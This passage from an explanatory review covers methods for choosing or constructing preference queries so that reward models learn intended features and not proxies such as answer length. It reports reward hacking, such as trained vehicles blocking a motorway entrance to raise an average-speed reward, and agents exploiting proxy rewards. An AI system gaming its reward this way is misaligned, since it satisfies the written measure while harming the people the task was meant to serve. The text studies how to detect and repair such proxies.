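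This raised accuracy on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where style is a poor guide to quality, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Guessing gives 50%, so the smaller model was no longer misled by style overall but still couldn't pick out the better answers. The weights have to be recomputed as the model learns. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%.

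Such a probe could also choose queries for people to label. It would flag a pair even if every committee member relied on formatting, because it measures how scores change after an edit, not how much members disagree. DynaCF gives such pairs less weight but doesn't collect new labels on them.

### Showing the best behaviour under each hypothesis

Another construction starts from the hypotheses and works out what each would lead to. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, did this for robots. A designer supplies the features, such as path length and the type of ground. The method then works as follows:

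1. It samples sets of feature weights from its current beliefs and keeps a few that differ widely.
2. It computes the best behaviour under each set.
3. It finds the pair of behaviours with the highest information gain.
4. It repeats this in altered environments, for example with gravel in place of grass, and shows a person the most informative pair it has found.

The last step matters because two rewards may lead to the same route on one map and different routes on another. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to choose a question whose correct answer is short, so that the best answer for correctness differs from the best answer for length.

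The study compared this method with one that used the same information gain to choose from a pool of random behaviours in random environments. A third method showed the best behaviour under the average belief, with random variations. Twenty-five people answered six queries per task for each method. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping a cup of coffee away from electronics, so the true reward was known. The table gives the median correlation between the learned and true rewards, and people's ratings of how easy the choices were, from 1 to 7.

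| Queries | Tabletop task | Navigation task | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Selected from random behaviours | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Variations on the current best behaviour | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

Constructed queries were significantly better than selected ones on navigation but not on the tabletop task. In simulated navigation, selecting from the pool of random behaviours did about as well as construction, which fits Sharma's result about broad pools. But the routes in that pool didn't have to reach the goal, and people found them harder to compare.

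Earlier work constructed behaviours for neural reward models too. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, use the trolley problem as an illustration. A reward that minimises deaths and one that forbids causing harm agree whenever one track is empty, and the training data may contain few other cases. Their method invents a behaviour τ that maximises

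J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be, p(τ) is how likely the behaviour is under a model of the environment, and λ sets the importance of realism. At λ = 0, the result can be incomprehensible to people, while a high λ rules out the unusual cases that the learner needs.

The method uses several versions of J, including committee disagreement and the highest predicted reward. Maximising predicted reward can expose a proxy that all committee members share. If they all reward length, for example, it produces an absurdly long response for a person to reject. A simulated user labelled each step of a behaviour as good, unsafe or neutral. In a navigation task, the final agent never entered an unsafe state, while agents trained by earlier methods failed 75% of the time.

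### Choosing between reward functions

A person can also compare the reward functions themselves. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is designing a flight-booking assistant. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight, but she writes a reward function that penalises only price and stopovers because she forgets overnight flights. She sees the assistant choose the right flight and stops revising the reward function. The assistant later books an overnight flight.

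Alice's choice of reward shows only which flight she considers best. The method therefore offers her two reward functions that ignore stopovers. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the second shows she would pay at least $2 to avoid flying overnight.

Comparing imperfect reward functions with each other can provide much more information than a single choice of the best one. Picking the best of ten gives at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. Comparing the ten in pairs can reveal their full order, which has 10! possibilities and so gives up to log₂ 10! ≈ 21.8 bits.

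The designer supplies the features, and the method chooses sets of reward functions by information gain. It assumes that a person is more likely to choose a reward function that produces better behaviour. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated people, 20 features and up to a million candidate rewards. Over 20 queries, the selected sets led to better choices in new environments than random sets or a single choice from all the candidates did.

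Real people might find such queries hard to answer, because two rewards that differ on many features can produce behaviours with different faults. The researchers therefore also designed *feature queries*, which fix most of the weights and ask the person to set one or a few, perhaps with sliders that show the effect on behaviour. This works only if people can understand the features. With a language model, showing these effects could require a separate training run for each candidate reward.

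### Asking about the features

The most direct query is a question such as "Should a longer answer win if it is no more accurate?" Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 write the questions, so the hypotheses came from the model rather than from a developer's list. Depending on the version, participants judged invented examples, answered yes-or-no questions or answered open questions.

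The study had 388 participants, who each spent up to five minutes on news recommendations, the ethics of stealing bread, or rules for valid email addresses. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements on new cases and was scored by the probability it gave to each person's actual answer. GPT-4's questions led to better predictions than instructions written by the participants in six of ten comparisons. For news, the questions also led to better predictions than participants' labels on articles from a pool, whether the articles were chosen at random or for variety. The study didn't compare GPT-4's questions with labels on articles chosen by committee disagreement.

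People's stated preferences can differ from their judgments. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A reward model trained on the stated rule would have mispredicted that judgment. For length, the stated rule may be the better guide. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* appeared to favour longer documents, but if asked, they might well have said that length alone shouldn't make a document better. If so, a direct question would identify the intended feature, while more comparisons would reinforce length as a proxy.

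### Repairing a proxy reward

Sometimes the proxy is already written down. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train an agent on a hand-written reward. They then compare its behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, an existing way of acting that is safe but not necessarily good. In one test, the written reward was the average speed of traffic, and the trained vehicles blocked a motorway entrance so that nobody could merge. When a reference policy that imitates human drivers doesn't block the entrance, the two behaviours form a conflicting pair, because the written reward is higher for the blockade but a person doesn't prefer it.

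The method adds a learned correction g to the written reward. Besides fitting the preferences, training minimises

λ₁ × (average g² where the written reward agreed with the person) + λ₂ × (average g² on the preferred behaviour where it disagreed).

The first term keeps the reward unchanged where it already works. The second penalizes raising the reward for mediocre driving more than lowering the reward for blocking the entrance.

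The tests covered traffic, pandemic rules, insulin doses and a small gridworld, with simulated preferences and three runs each. After two rounds of corrections, the method beat every alternative in three environments and matched the best one in traffic. Its final results matched or beat those of all the alternatives.

One of those alternatives also corrected the written reward, but chose pairs by committee disagreement from the trained agent's own behaviour. It did worse, and adding the new training terms closed the gap only in the traffic task. It probably did worse because two clips from an agent that exploits a proxy often show the same exploit. The reference policy provides the contrast, and even a randomly initialised one worked well. In the insulin task, however, much longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

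### When an edit changes too much

A badly selected pair usually wastes a label, but a badly constructed one can mislead the learner. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, the short answer says that exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress. The lengthened answer also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol. Someone might choose it for the advice, and the learner would count that choice as a preference for length.

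Suppose a developer pads the wrong answers to create conflicts, and in 30% of pairs the padding adds something that people value more than correctness. If people choose the padded answer 80% of the time in those pairs and 20% of the time in the rest, the correct answer wins 62% of the time overall instead of 80%. A learner that stops at a lead of four then settles on "long" in 12% of runs instead of 0.4%, though it still calculates odds of 256 to 1 in favor of its choice.

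People may also judge constructed pairs differently from natural ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people's preference for lists was much stronger on edited pairs than in the original training data, and their preference for jargon was weaker. They suggest that a feature is easier to notice when it is the main difference between two responses.

### Proxies that nobody has named

Editing tests only the features someone has listed. A developer listing possible proxies would probably not have thought of the signed distance that misled the feeding robot in Tien and colleagues' experiments. Asking the person about features wouldn't have helped either, because distance to the mouth was the right feature.

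Queries constructed by optimising a learned reward can expose such a mistake even if the developer hasn't identified it beforehand. Anyone comparing the trained robot's behaviour with a clumsy but normal attempt at feeding would have seen the problem. But the developer still has to try the situations in which the fault appears. A learner that constructs its own queries can also miss a whole subject, as in Freund and colleagues' example of coding and medical questions, whereas random pairs from real use eventually cover it.
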